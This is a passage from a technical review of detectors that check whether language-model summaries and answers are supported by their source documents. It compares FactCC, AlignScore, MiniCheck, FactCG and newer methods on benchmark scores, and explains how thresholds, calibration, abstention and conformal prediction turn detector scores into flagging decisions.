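In one example, "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux", and in another, a debt of $12.6 million becomes $3.45 million. The program also repeats or deletes random words so that the model learns to tolerate clumsy wording.

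This produced 1,003,355 examples, about half of them unsupported, at almost no cost. A BERT model was trained on them, with the full article and one summary sentence at a time as input. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.2% on the 503 hand-labelled sentences, compared with about 52% for the same model trained on NLI or fact-checking data.

A second version of FactCC also highlights the relevant passage in the article and the suspect words in the summary. With these highlights, crowd workers took 178 seconds per item instead of 225. Their agreement rose from 0.16 to 0.25 but was still low (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement).

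Laban and colleagues later tested a classifier trained on the same artificial data on all six datasets in their benchmark:

| Dataset | Balanced accuracy of the FactCC classifier (%) |
|---|---|
| FactCC | 75.9 |
| CoGenSumm | 63.1 |
| Polytope | 61.0 |
| SummEval | 60.1 |
| FRANK | 59.4 |
| XSumFaith | 57.6 |
| **Average** | **62.8** |

The classifier lost most of its advantage outside its own dataset. Its average was only 1.5 points above that of an NLI model run on whole documents, and it did worse than that model on SummEval and FRANK. One likely reason is that the rules only rearrange material from the article, so no training example contains an invented detail. Summaries in XSumFaith often add details, such as the year of an election. Kryściński and colleagues also found that most of FactCC's mistakes involved common-sense errors, which people notice easily but which are hard to produce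 by rule.

The histogram version of SummaC was trained on some of the same examples and still did well on most of the six datasets. Its training adjusted only about 50 weights, rather than a whole network as in FactCC, and left its NLI model fixed, so it had little room to fit the peculiarities of the rules.

### Seven tasks in one score

AlignScore, a detector from 2023, takes its training examples from existing datasets instead. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) lists the seven tasks it combines: NLI, question answering, fact verification, paraphrase identification, sentence similarity, information retrieval and summarisation. Each example becomes a pair of texts with a label for how well the second agrees with the first. For example, a question-answering example becomes a passage and a statement made from the question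 and its answer. The training set has 4.7 million pairs, and training took five days on eight GPUs.

Paraphrase and similarity data fit this scheme less well than NLI data, because a pair may be labelled "not a paraphrase" only because the second sentence leaves something out, even though the first sentence supports it. AlignScore uses three forms of label (yes or no, three classes, and a number from 0 to 1). Its support score can come from the three-class output alone, which may limit the effect of these mismatched labels.

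AlignScore splits the source at sentence boundaries into chunks of about 350 tokens, counted as words separated by spaces. It scores each output sentence against every chunk. Like SummaC, it then keeps the highest score for each sentence and averages these scores. A 1,000-word article makes about three chunks, so a four-sentence summary needs about 12 comparisons.

A chunk of this size can hold both sentences about Mara Lind and the library's second branch, whereas a detector limited to single source sentences cannot combine them. A detector that checks one chunk at a time still cannot combine evidence split between two chunks.

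On the 11 datasets of the *TRUE* comparison, Wang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 86.2 for AlignScore and 82.5 for SummaC. Three of those datasets closely resemble AlignScore's training data. AlignScore still leads without them, with an average of 82.0 against 78.7 for SummaC.

AlignScore can be insensitive to a changed name and oversensitive to formatting. When Wang and colleagues misspelled "Marie Louise" as "Mari Louze" in a supported claim, the score fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. When they wrote "2000 ft" instead of "2,000 ft", it fell from 0.98 to 0.02. AlignScore's developers had used a language model to create wrong answers for the question-answering examples in its training data, and Wang and colleagues found that many of these were the same as the right answers or very similar.

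After removing such examples and several whole datasets, Wang and colleagues trained on 452,000 pairs, about a tenth of the original number. Using the same kind of base model as AlignScore, they raised average AUROC on three benchmarks from AlignScore's 83.2 to 84.1. They reached 86.4 by starting from a DeBERTa model already trained on NLI and adding examples with altered names and numbers. But that DeBERTa model scored 82.1 before any of this training, about a point below AlignScore. A newer NLI model could therefore provide most of the improvement that AlignScore's base model had gained from 4.7 million examples.

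### Documents written to order

*MiniCheck* (2024) used a large language model to write training examples that need several pieces of evidence. Its main procedure starts with a human-written claim and builds a document around it.

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when read together.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all of these sentences in its own words. This document and the claim make a supported example.
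4. GPT-4 writes another document with one of the sentences left out. If the missing fact no longer follows from what remains, this document and the claim make an unsupported example.

One of their claims is that more than 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which has a capacity of 3,000. The generated document only implies that capacity, by mentioning that the stadium used to hold 1,500 people and that renovations doubled the number of seats. Without the sentence about the renovations, the document still supports the statement about the caravan but not the figure of 3,000. The shorter document can therefore serve both as a source that supports one part of the claim and as a source that doesn't support the whole.

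Even with a sentence left out, 53% of the documents from the fourth step still supported the claim, according to GPT-4's checks, and the developers discarded them.

A second procedure starts with real news articles, so that the model being trained also sees natural documents. GPT-4 summarises each third of an article in one sentence. The procedure then deletes one sentence at a time from that third, and GPT-4 checks after each deletion whether every fact in the summary still follows. GPT-4 also compares the summary with the other two thirds, which may support some of the same facts in different words.

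The two procedures together produced about 14,000 examples. For the best version of MiniCheck, the developers added 21,000 examples from ANLI, the dataset of sentences written to fool NLI models. They treated examples labeled "neutral" or "contradiction" as unsupported. They then trained Flan-T5, a language model with 770 million parameters, on this mixture.

Adding the synthetic examples to the ANLI examples raised average balanced accuracy from 59.9% to 74.7%. Removing only the examples built from claims lowered it to 72.7%, and removing only those built from articles lowered it to 71.5%. The synthetic examples helped even though many of their labels were doubtful. When three of the researchers checked 80 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic label for 80% of one kind and 78% of the other. Some of the disagreements were matters of judgement, such as whether a couple who lived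 in a town after their wedding had also married there.

### LLM-AggreFact and the comparison with GPT-4

MiniCheck's developers tested it on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark they built from ten hand-labelled datasets. It covers summaries, answers based on retrieved documents, and statements that were matched to a document only after they were written. The model that generated those statements never saw the document, so an unsupported claim among them shows a lack of evidence rather than a misreading. The developers left out datasets such as HaluEval, in which a language model was instructed to make errors.

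| Dataset | Text being checked | Unsupported | AlignScore | MiniCheck | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries | 10% | 52.4 | 69.9 | 66.7 |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 49% | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| TofuEval-MediaS | Interview summaries | 24% | 69.2 | 73.6 | 71.4 |
| TofuEval-MeetB | Summaries of council meetings | 19% | 72.6 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences and their citations | 69% | 66.0 | 72.2 | 80.4 |
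| REVEAL | Steps in a model's reasoning | 77% | 85.3 | 86.2 | 87.8 |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | 27% | 69.6 | 74.6 | 67.6 |
| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts from model answers | 76% | 74.3 | 74.7 | 79.9 |
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 20% | 58.3 | 59.0 | 59.2 |
| LFQA | Long answers to everyday questions | 41% | 84.5 | 85.2 | 83.1 |
| **Average** | | | **70.4** | **74.7** | **75.3** |

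The scores are balanced accuracies in percent, using the same fixed threshold for all datasets. In 2024, MiniCheck scored almost as high as GPT-4 on average and slightly higher than Claude 3 Opus (74.1%). Checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 in computing time with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4, more than 400 times as much.

Although the averages are similar, scores on single datasets differ by up to eight points. GPT-4 was well ahead on WiCE, and MiniCheck was well ahead on ClaimVerify. Document length doesn't explain this, because both datasets have long documents (about 1,700 and 1,800 words on average). On ExpertQA, all three detectors were only about nine points better than guessing.

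The kind of examples in a model's NLI training set mattered much more than their number. An 11-billion-parameter model trained on 1.7 million NLI examples averaged 61.0%, almost 14 points below MiniCheck, which is about one-fourteenth its size.

The researchers also tested claim splitting on the same benchmark. They broke each claim into its facts, usually two to four, and accepted the claim only if the detector found support for all of them. This lowered MiniCheck's average by 1.4 points and raised GPT-4's by 0.3, while requiring two to four times as many checks. AlignScore and the version of SummaC that takes the maximum and then the mean each gained about a point. MiniCheck may have had less to gain because its training examples already require it to check several facts at once. Splitting still shows which part of a claim lacks support, unlike MiniCheck's single score for the whole claim.

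Rewriting claims so that each could stand alone, for instance by replacing pronouns with names, didn't help either. It left GPT-4's average unchanged and lowered MiniCheck's by 0.6 points, perhaps because the source often makes clear who a pronoun refers to.

The LLM-AggreFact benchmark has since gained an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth. Its *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, which covers models from 2024, ranked Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B first. This larger successor to MiniCheck was trained on examples from the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It outperformed much bigger general models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the latest GPT-4 versions at the time.

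### Longer chains of evidence

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) asked in *FactCG* whether MiniCheck's training examples were as complicated as real outputs. They used GPT-4o to list the relations between people, places and things in a document, and counted how many linked relations each supported claim depended on. In MiniCheck's examples based on news articles, 71% of claims depended on a single relation, compared with 43% to 51% in RAGTruth's real outputs, depending on the task.

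Lei and colleagues therefore build claims from longer chains of relations. GPT-4o extracts a network of relations from a document, a program selects a chain of three or four, and GPT-4o writes a claim that mentions everything in the chain. To make an unsupported example, GPT-4o rewrites the document without one of the relations. They added about 2,000 such examples to MiniCheck's training data, along with about 14,600 made from existing datasets of questions that need several facts to answer.

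The way each example is constructed determines its label, so no language model has to judge whether the document supports the claim. MiniCheck's procedures had relied on GPT-4 for some labels, which could pass GPT-4's mistakes on to the detector. FactCG still depends on GPT-4o to remove the relation completely and change nothing else that matters.

The best version of FactCG, built on DeBERTa with about 400 million parameters, averaged 77.2% balanced accuracy on the 11 datasets. MiniCheck averaged 75.5% and GPT-4o 75.9%. The small models' figures use a separate threshold for each dataset. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, FactCG scored 75.6%, slightly below GPT-4o, so its lead depends on having labelled examples to tune the threshold.

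Lei and colleagues also tested whether the detectors use the evidence. They took supported claims from WiCE that need at least two source sentences, and deleted sentences so that no complete set of evidence remained. A detector that combines the evidence should accept the claim before the deletion and reject it afterwards. AlignScore rejected only 18% of the claims it had correctly accepted before the deletion. When both used DeBERTa, MiniCheck rejected 38% and FactCG rejected 45%. The highest rate for any version of FactCG was 54%.

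Many correct verdicts therefore didn't depend on all the evidence. A detector can often reach the right verdict from the topic, or from the part of the claim that the document still supports. FactCG was also trained on documents with a piece of evidence deleted, so this test may favour it, but it still accepted about half of the claims after their support was removed. Ordinary accuracy figures don't show this weakness.

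### Paraphrases as extra supervision

Two detectors from 2026 make further use of existing examples by paraphrasing them. If a document supports a claim, it should also support a rewording of the claim, so the detector's score should barely change.

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection*, build this into the training of a detector called CCHD. They back-translate each document and claim through French. Write y for the correct label, ŷ for the detector's prediction on the original pair, and ŷₚ for its prediction on the paraphrased pair. Training minimises the usual error on the original, CE(y, ŷ), subject to

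J(ŷ, ŷₚ) ≤ ε₁ and CE(y, ŷₚ) ≤ ε₂,

where CE is cross-entropy, J measures how far apart two predictions are, and ε₁ and ε₂ are tolerances. J is zero when the predictions agree and about 0.27 when they are 0.9 and 0.6. The first condition makes the two predictions similar, and the second makes the prediction on the paraphrase correct. During training, each condition has a weight that grows as long as the detector violates it.

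CCHD averaged an F1 of 79.7 on LLM-AggreFact. Requiring similar predictions for both wordings helped more than adding the paraphrases as labelled examples. The first alone gave an average F1 of 78.4, and the second alone gave 77.4.

*CPIL* goes further and trains the detector to compare examples with each other. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Efficient Document-Grounded Factuality Detection via Cross-Paraphrastic Invariance Learning*, start with a document, a claim and a label, and back-translate the document and claim through French, Spanish and Chinese. Together with the original, this gives up to four versions of one example. They then form two kinds of pairing:

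- two versions of the same document and claim, which should have similar vectors
- a supported claim and an unsupported claim about the same document, which should have different vectors

With the library notice as the document, "The renovation cost $2 million" should be grouped with a rewording of it and separated from "The renovation cost $5 million". All three claims are about the same document, so the model can't separate them by topic and has to learn from the figures.

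CPIL's network reads the document and claim together, as a cross-encoder does, and produces one vector for the pair. Writing s⁺ for the cosine between two versions of one example and s⁻ for the cosine between examples with opposite labels, the loss for the first stage of training is

max(0, s⁻ − s⁺ + 1.5).

The loss reaches zero only when s⁺ exceeds s⁻ by at least 1.5, for instance when they are 0.9 and −0.6. Each round of training concentrates on opposite-label pairs that the network still scores as similar, but skips the most similar ones because their labels may be wrong. In a second stage, the network is trained as an ordinary classifier to output "supported" or "unsupported". The trained network processes each document and claim once, with no paraphrasing.

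Chen and colleagues used 2% or 3% (about 330 or 500) of the roughly 16,700 examples released with FactCG. The F1 scores below are averages over the 11 datasets and treat supported claims as the positive class. The published figures aren't enough to recalculate the scores with unsupported claims as the positive class.

| Detector | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| SummaC, maximum then mean | 67.3 |
| AlignScore | 74.2 |
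| MiniCheck | 76.5 |
| FactCG | 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 78.2 |
| Mistral-Nemo, 12 billion parameters | 78.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 79.3 |
| CCHD | 79.7 |
| CPIL, 2% of examples | 81.0 |
| CPIL, 3% of examples | 81.6 |

CPIL's lead is less reliable than it looks, because a detector can get a high score on this F1 by accepting nearly every claim in datasets where most claims are supported. About 92% of CPIL's advantage over FactCG comes from two such datasets, AggreFact-CNN and ExpertQA. A detector that accepted every claim would score about 95 and 89 on them, and CPIL scored 94.8 and 87.4. On WiCE, where most claims are unsupported, CPIL scored 55.8 and FactCG scored 69.9.

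The tests with parts of the method removed, all at the 2% setting, have the same weakness:

| Version of CPIL | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 81.0 |
| Random pairs in place of the paraphrase pairs | 78.8 |
| No selection of difficult opposite-label pairs | 78.6 |
| Both kinds of pair chosen at random | 77.4 |
| No pairing stage, paraphrases added as ordinary examples | 77.3 |
| No pairing stage | 76.8 |
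| Random pairs in place of the opposite-label pairs | 76.2 |

The pairing stage appears to add about four points, with the largest drop when opposite-label claims are no longer matched by document. But AggreFact-CNN and ExpertQA again account for about four fifths of that gain. An ordinary classifier trained on about 330 examples also came within half a point of FactCG, so either a few hundred examples are nearly enough for this task, or average F1 doesn't distinguish these detectors well.

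Paraphrasing a claim can change whether the source supports it. Kryściński and colleagues give an example of a faithful back-translation in which "the picture" becomes "photos" and "bribery charges" become "bribery allegations". A strict reader could reject either change. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to names, quantities, times or negations could make a label wrong, but they kept every back-translation without checking it by hand.

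The choice of language had a large and inconsistent effect. With 2% of the examples, CPIL scored 78.0 when it used only Spanish, 74.1 with French and 73.1 with Chinese. The French and Chinese scores were lower than the score with no pairing stage. For CCHD, French gave the best average. Faulty translations may partly explain these differences, but neither study measured how often a translation changed the correct label.

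### Small detectors or large language models?

CPIL outperformed language models from 2024 that have 7 to 12 billion parameters. This is little evidence that it would outperform the large models that a developer could now use as judges.

A more recent comparison, *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (October 2026), tests Astra, a frontier language model, against Jev, a verifier that returns a decision without generating text. Jev is more general than MiniCheck or FactCG. *GauntletScore* (2026) says such "decision models" can answer any yes-or-no question with a probability, and contrasts them with small models trained on examples of supported and unsupported claims.

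The average scores of Jev and Astra on LLM-AggreFact differed by 0.6 points. Jev scored higher on six datasets and Astra on five. The gap averaged 4.6 points on nine of the datasets and was much larger on the other two. On ExpertQA, Jev scored 60.5 and Astra 46.1, which is worse than guessing. On AggreFact-CNN, Jev scored 48.7 and Astra 68.8.

Each dataset contributed only about 45 claims, so these gaps are very uncertain. If the sample from AggreFact-CNN had the usual 10% of unsupported claims, it contained four or five of them, and a different verdict on just one would change balanced accuracy by ten points or more. The test can't establish which system is better on news summaries, and the two may make different mistakes even though they nearly tied overall.

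Results on the published leaderboard also vary by dataset. *GauntletScore*, from November 2026, reports a best score of 76.5 on AggreFact-CNN, where the six systems with the highest overall averages scored between 63.9 and 67.8. For checking news summaries, the overall leader could therefore be a much worse choice than the best system on that dataset.

A detector like MiniCheck takes a document and a claim and needs no instructions, whereas a general model's result can depend on how the question is worded. In *Just Ask Jev* (2026), Jev's AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.79 with a general question and 0.88 with one written for faithfulness. Large language models used as judges may also favour their own outputs, hallucinate while evaluating, and give results that are hard to reproduce, according to Oukelmoun and colleagues.

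Small detectors are still cheaper, but the 400-fold difference was based on GPT-4's price in 2024. Even then, the ratio depended heavily on which model was the judge. GPT-3.5 cost $4.75 for the same claims, about 20 times as much as *MiniCheck*, and was five points less accurate. Checking a whole summary in one request also reduced GPT-4's cost on the two TofuEval datasets from $16.70 to $6.72, with about the same accuracy. This saving mostly disappears when every claim has its own retrieved documents.

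Small detectors are most useful for checking large volumes of text. A biography of 110 to 150 words can contain 26 to 41 facts, and comparing each with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. At GPT-4's average price per claim in 2024, these checks would have cost one to two dollars per biography. A small detector can also run on an organisation's own hardware. FactCG took 103 minutes on a single graphics processor to score LLM-AggreFact, including choosing thresholds.

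A large language model is a more reasonable choice when there are few outputs to check, a reviewer wants a written explanation, or the evidence is scattered across several documents. MiniCheck was trained only on English data, and the MiniCheck paper gives no results for evidence spread over separate documents. A developer would need to test either kind of detector on a labelled sample of the text it will check before relying on it, because the two kinds have similar average scores and results vary widely between datasets.

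A small verifier and a large model can also work in sequence. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* studies this arrangement, in which the small verifier scores every claim and only those with uncertain scores go to the large model. If a tenth of the 13,000 claims in the 2024 comparison had gone to GPT-4, the total cost would have been about $11 instead of $107. The saving is worthwhile only if the small verifier's confident verdicts are usually right, because the large model doesn't check those claims.

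## Turning a score into a decision: thresholds

Sending only uncertain claims to a larger model requires a rule for which scores count as uncertain. Every detector needs a similar rule for which outputs to flag. Some research leaves users to choose the threshold. For instance, *Provenance* (Sankararaman, Yasin and colleagues, 2024) describes an NLI-based score that "can be thresholded" and reports results as AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

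### Why 0.5 has no fixed meaning

Detectors use different scales. According to *MiniCheck*, AlignScore runs from 0 to 1, the version of SummaC that takes the maximum and then the mean runs from −1 to 1, and QAFactEval, which compares answers to questions about the two texts, runs from 0 to 5. A score of 0.5 is in the middle of AlignScore's scale but near the bottom of QAFactEval's. The thresholds in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) vary even more, with values of −0.001, −174.0, 6.3 and 0.6 for detectors based on a language model's uncertainty or internal activity, where higher scores mean a higher risk.

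Scores on the same 0-to-1 scale can also measure different things. An entailment probability of 0.5 means that the NLI model rates entailment as likely as not. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors, so whether 0.5 indicates a close match depends on how the embedding model spreads sentences out. A trained classifier's score also reflects the share of unsupported examples in its training data. In MiniCheck's two sets of synthetic examples, 42% and 65% of the claims are unsupported, compared with 10% in the AggreFact-CNN test set.

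### Three ways to choose a threshold

The simplest threshold is the midpoint of the detector's scale. *MiniCheck* uses it for every detector it tests, which gives 0.5 for most of them and 0 for a scale from −1 to 1. This requires no labelled examples from the setting where the detector will be used, but it relies on the midpoint separating supported from unsupported text equally well in every setting.

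Laban and colleagues chose the threshold for each of their six datasets that gave the highest balanced accuracy on a validation set, a labelled part of the dataset kept apart from the test. Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, maximised the Youden index, which is recall minus the false positive rate. Maximising either measure on the same data selects the same threshold, because the Youden index equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1.

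Tuning of this kind requires labelled outputs of both classes from the target setting, and the rarer class can be very small. The validation set of AggreFact-CNN has 459 claims, about 60 (13%) of which are unsupported. If a threshold catches 70% of those 60, the 95% margin of error on its recall is about 12 percentage points. Tuning also assumes that later outputs will resemble the validation set. Laban and colleagues made this likely for three of their datasets by putting every second summary in the validation set, so both halves contain summaries by the same systems and possibly of the same articles. Developers can lose this similarity if their documents or language model change after tuning.

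Chen and colleagues also tuned a threshold for each task when they tested CPIL, but they maximised F1 with supported claims as the positive class. If several thresholds tied, they chose the one closest to 0.5. Tuning for F1 needs the same labelled data as tuning for balanced accuracy, but it can select a very different threshold because F1 depends on the share of supported claims.

### The same detectors with and without tuning

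An appendix to *MiniCheck* shows how much the choice of rule matters by comparing average balanced accuracy on the ten LLM-AggreFact datasets under the fixed midpoint and under a threshold tuned on each dataset's validation set.

| Detector | Fixed midpoint | Tuned for each dataset | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model with 11 billion parameters | 61.0 | 62.9 | 1.9 |
| SummaC, histogram | 62.1 | 71.3 | 9.2 |
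| SummaC, maximum then mean | 67.9 | 70.4 | 2.5 |
| AlignScore | 70.4 | 72.2 | 1.8 |
| MiniCheck trained on ANLI only | 59.9 | 69.1 | 9.2 |
| MiniCheck | 74.7 | 75.1 | 0.4 |

Tuning the threshold reverses the ranking of the two versions of SummaC. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the histogram version is almost six points behind the simpler one, but with tuning it is a point ahead. On REVEAL, which contains steps in a model's reasoning, tuning raises the histogram version's balanced accuracy from 67.7% to 87.3%. Its scores therefore ranked those claims well, but 0.5 was the wrong threshold.

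The last two rows also show that MiniCheck's synthetic training examples raised balanced accuracy by 14.8 points with a fixed threshold, but by only 6.0 points with tuned thresholds. More than half of the gain at the fixed threshold therefore came from moving scores to the correct side of 0.5, and the rest came from separating supported and unsupported claims better. Moving the scores still helps a developer who has no labelled data, but one with a few hundred labelled claims could get much of the same benefit by moving the threshold.

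Tuning the threshold can also lower accuracy slightly. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy fell by 0.4 to 0.8 points on four of the ten datasets, presumably because thresholds that suited the validation claims were slightly worse for the test claims. *MiniCheck* notes that most detectors return scores near the ends of the scale, so small changes to the threshold have little effect.

### Precision depends on the base rate

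Balanced accuracy has the advantage that it doesn't change with the share of hallucinated outputs, known as the base rate. For the same reason, it doesn't tell a developer how many flags will be correct. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinated outputs and wrongly flags 10% of faithful ones. Its balanced accuracy is 85% at any base rate, but its precision varies widely, as these counts for 1,000 outputs show:

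| Base rate | Hallucinated and flagged | Faithful but flagged | Precision | Hallucinated share of passed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 240 | 70 | 77% | 8.7% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% | 2.4% |
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% | 0.5% |

At a base rate of 2%, six out of seven flags are false alarms, although the detector itself has not changed. With recall r, false positive rate f and base rate π, the general formula is

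precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

The detector would have to lower its false positive rate from 10% to 1.6% for half of its flags to be correct at a 2% base rate and the same recall. It is still useful without that change, since about 0.5% of the outputs it passes are hallucinated, compared with 2% of all outputs. But reviewers who see mostly false alarms may stop taking the flags seriously.

Precision measured on a benchmark can be far too optimistic for a system that rarely hallucinates, because benchmarks usually contain a larger share of hallucinations. In LLM-AggreFact, the share of unsupported claims ranges from 10% to 77%. A developer can correct for this by estimating the system's hallucination rate from a random sample of real outputs and recalculating precision with that rate, provided that recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

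### How F1 can reward a useless detector

F1 combines precision and recall, so it also depends on the base rate. If a share p of the claims is supported and a detector passes every claim, its recall on supported claims is 1 and its precision is p. Its F1 for the supported class is then

F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

When p is 0.9, this is 1.8 / 1.9 = 0.947, from a detector that never catches a hallucination. Its balanced accuracy is 50%.

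*MiniCheck* gives the class shares needed to calculate this minimum for ten of the 11 datasets on which Chen and colleagues tested CPIL, but not for the other one, RAGTruth. The F1 scores below are percentages for the supported class, and "CPIL" is the version trained on 3% of the examples.

| Dataset | Supported claims | F1 from passing everything | FactCG | CPIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 90% | 94.7 | 78.4 | 94.8 |
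| AggreFact-XSum | 51% | 67.5 | 74.5 | 72.3 |
| TofuEval-MediaS | 76% | 86.4 | 84.0 | 87.4 |
| TofuEval-MeetB | 81% | 89.5 | 80.1 | 87.1 |
| WiCE | 31% | 47.3 | 69.9 | 55.8 |
| REVEAL | 23% | 37.4 | 80.5 | 83.5 |
| ClaimVerify | 73% | 84.4 | 83.5 | 90.0 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 24% | 38.7 | 63.4 | 68.4 |
| ExpertQA | 80% | 88.9 | 58.5 | 87.4 |
| LFQA | 59% | 74.2 | 89.1 | 89.6 |

CPIL did no better than this minimum on AggreFact-CNN, TofuEval-MeetB and ExpertQA, allowing for rounding in the class shares. It scored far above the minimum on REVEAL, FactCheck-GPT and LFQA, which shows that it can separate the two classes.

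FactCG scores below the minimum on five of the eleven datasets. Using FactCG on the other six and no detector on those five would give an average F1 of 82.5, higher than CPIL's 81.6. Average F1 is therefore a poor basis for ranking detectors, because it can rise when a detector is switched off.

The older detectors' low scores also raise a question about how their thresholds were set. Chen and colleagues say they tuned every detector's threshold to maximise F1 on the validation claims. On AggreFact-CNN, 87% of those claims are supported, so a threshold low enough to pass every claim gives an F1 of 93. A tuned threshold should do at least that well on the validation claims and nearly as well on the test claims, which contain even fewer unsupported ones. But FactCG scored 78.4 on the test claims, and the simpler version of SummaC scored 55.2. The older detectors probably ran with other thresholds,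 or the search did not include very low values. Either way, part of CPIL's lead may come from its threshold.

The same problem occurs when hallucinated outputs are the positive class and are common. Faujdar and Kadvani tested five inexpensive detectors on HaluEval's summaries, about half of which are hallucinated. BERTScore, which compares two texts by matching the vectors of their individual words, had the lowest AUROC of the five (0.469, slightly worse than chance) but the highest F1 (0.658), because it flagged almost every summary. The detector with the highest AUROC (0.574) had the lowest F1 (0.518). Faujdar and Kadvani had tuned all the thresholds for balanced accuracy, but tuning can't help much when a score barely separates the classes.

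### Turning scores into probabilities

A detector's scores are *calibrated* if they match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the outputs with a support score of 0.8 are supported. Researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the outputs by score into bins, often ten, and find the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of outputs that are supported. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin. For example, if the outputs in one bin score 0.95 on average but only 70% of them are supported, that bin's gap is 0.25.

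Developers can correct poor calibration afterwards with labelled examples. *Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve that converts a raw score s into a probability,

q = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)),

where a and b are two numbers learned from the examples. *Isotonic regression* fits a series of steps that never go down as the score rises. Suppose four equally large groups of outputs, in order of raw score, turn out to be 20%, 60%, 50% and 90% supported. Isotonic regression merges the two middle groups, which are in the wrong order, and gives both a probability of 55%. It can follow more complicated patterns than Platt scaling but needs more data.

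Both methods give the scores a meaning that a developer can use to set a threshold, but they don't make the detector better at telling supported from unsupported text. They keep the scores in the same order, apart from ties, so AUROC hardly changes.

*HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) presents a detector built around calibrated scores. The detector divides the source and output into windows of 320 tokens and runs two existing NLI models on them. A simple classifier then combines the NLI probabilities with the lengths of the texts and the number of words they share. Goswami and Kurra trained the classifier five times, each time leaving out a different fifth of the data and scoring that fifth, so that no classifier scored outputs it was trained on. They then calibrated these scores, using Platt scaling for question answering and isotonic regression for summaries and dialogue.

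They chose the threshold with the highest F1 among those with a precision of at least 70%. As support scores, the thresholds are 0.623 for summaries, 0.605 for question answering and 0.579 for dialogue. (The paper gives the matching probabilities of hallucination: 0.377, 0.395 and 0.421.)

| HaluEval task | Precision | Recall | F1 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.712 | 0.851 | 0.776 | 0.011 |
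| Question answering | 0.984 | 0.974 | 0.979 | 0.005 |
| Dialogue | 0.706 | 0.776 | 0.739 | 0.013 |

The calibration errors are tiny, but Goswami and Kurra appear to have measured them on the same scores they used to fit the calibration. Isotonic regression in particular can fit its training data very closely, so the errors on new outputs are probably larger.

The question-answering result may also depend on a quirk of HaluEval. Faujdar and Kadvani found that the dataset's wrong answers share more words with the source than its right answers do. Using word overlap alone as a sign of hallucination gave an AUROC of 0.817. A classifier trained on HaluEval with text length and word overlap among its inputs could learn this pattern, which would not help on ordinary answers and might hurt. Sinha's imitation of the NLI part of this detector flagged 57% of HaluEval's faithful answers, whereas the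 figures above imply a false positive rate below 2%.

Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a detector was calibrated on data in which half the outputs are hallucinated, and it gives a new output a 90% probability of hallucination, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 2% of outputs are hallucinated in actual use, and the scores within each class are distributed as before, the odds must be multiplied by 2/98, which gives 0.18 to 1, or a probability of 16%. Without this adjustment, the detector would report a 90% probability of hallucination for an output that is probably faithful.

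### Leaving doubtful outputs undecided

A developer can set two thresholds, flag outputs that score below the lower one, pass those above the upper one and send the rest to a person or a stronger model. Leaving the middle cases undecided by the detector is called *abstaining*. It works best when the detector's mistakes are concentrated among its middle scores, and it does little when nearly all scores are extreme.

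Goswami and Kurra had their detector abstain on the roughly 10% of outputs it was least confident about. Precision rose from 0.712 to 0.798 for summaries, from 0.706 to 0.783 for dialogue, and from 0.984 to 0.998 for question answering. F1 barely changed for summaries (0.776 to 0.782) and fell for dialogue (0.739 to 0.724).

Recall, calculated from precision and F1, fell from 85% to about 77% for summaries and from 78% to about 67% for dialogue. Some of the gain in precision therefore came from flagging fewer hallucinated outputs, much as it would have with a stricter rule for flagging. Abstaining is worthwhile if the person or model checking the undecided outputs finds the hallucinations among them. At 10,000 outputs a day, there would be about 1,000 to check.

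### Thresholds with a guarantee

*Split conformal prediction* chooses a threshold that catches a specified share of hallucinations, such as 90%, without assuming that the scores are calibrated. It's called "split" because the examples used to set the threshold are kept apart from those used to train the detector. If α is the share of hallucinations that the developer is willing to miss, the steps are:

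1. Collect n outputs that people have labelled as hallucinated.
2. Score them with the detector and sort the support scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.
4. Use the kth score as the threshold, and flag every new output that scores at or below it.

For example, take 19 hallucinated outputs with these invented support scores:

0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.14, 0.18, 0.21, 0.26, 0.30, 0.34, 0.39, 0.43, 0.48, 0.55, 0.61, 0.68, 0.74, 0.83, 0.95

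For a miss rate of at most 10%, α is 0.1 and k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 18th score is 0.83, so the detector flags every output that scores 0.83 or less. A new hallucinated output is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places in the order, from below 0.03 to above 0.95. In 18 of those places it scores 0.83 or less, so the detector has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of catching it.

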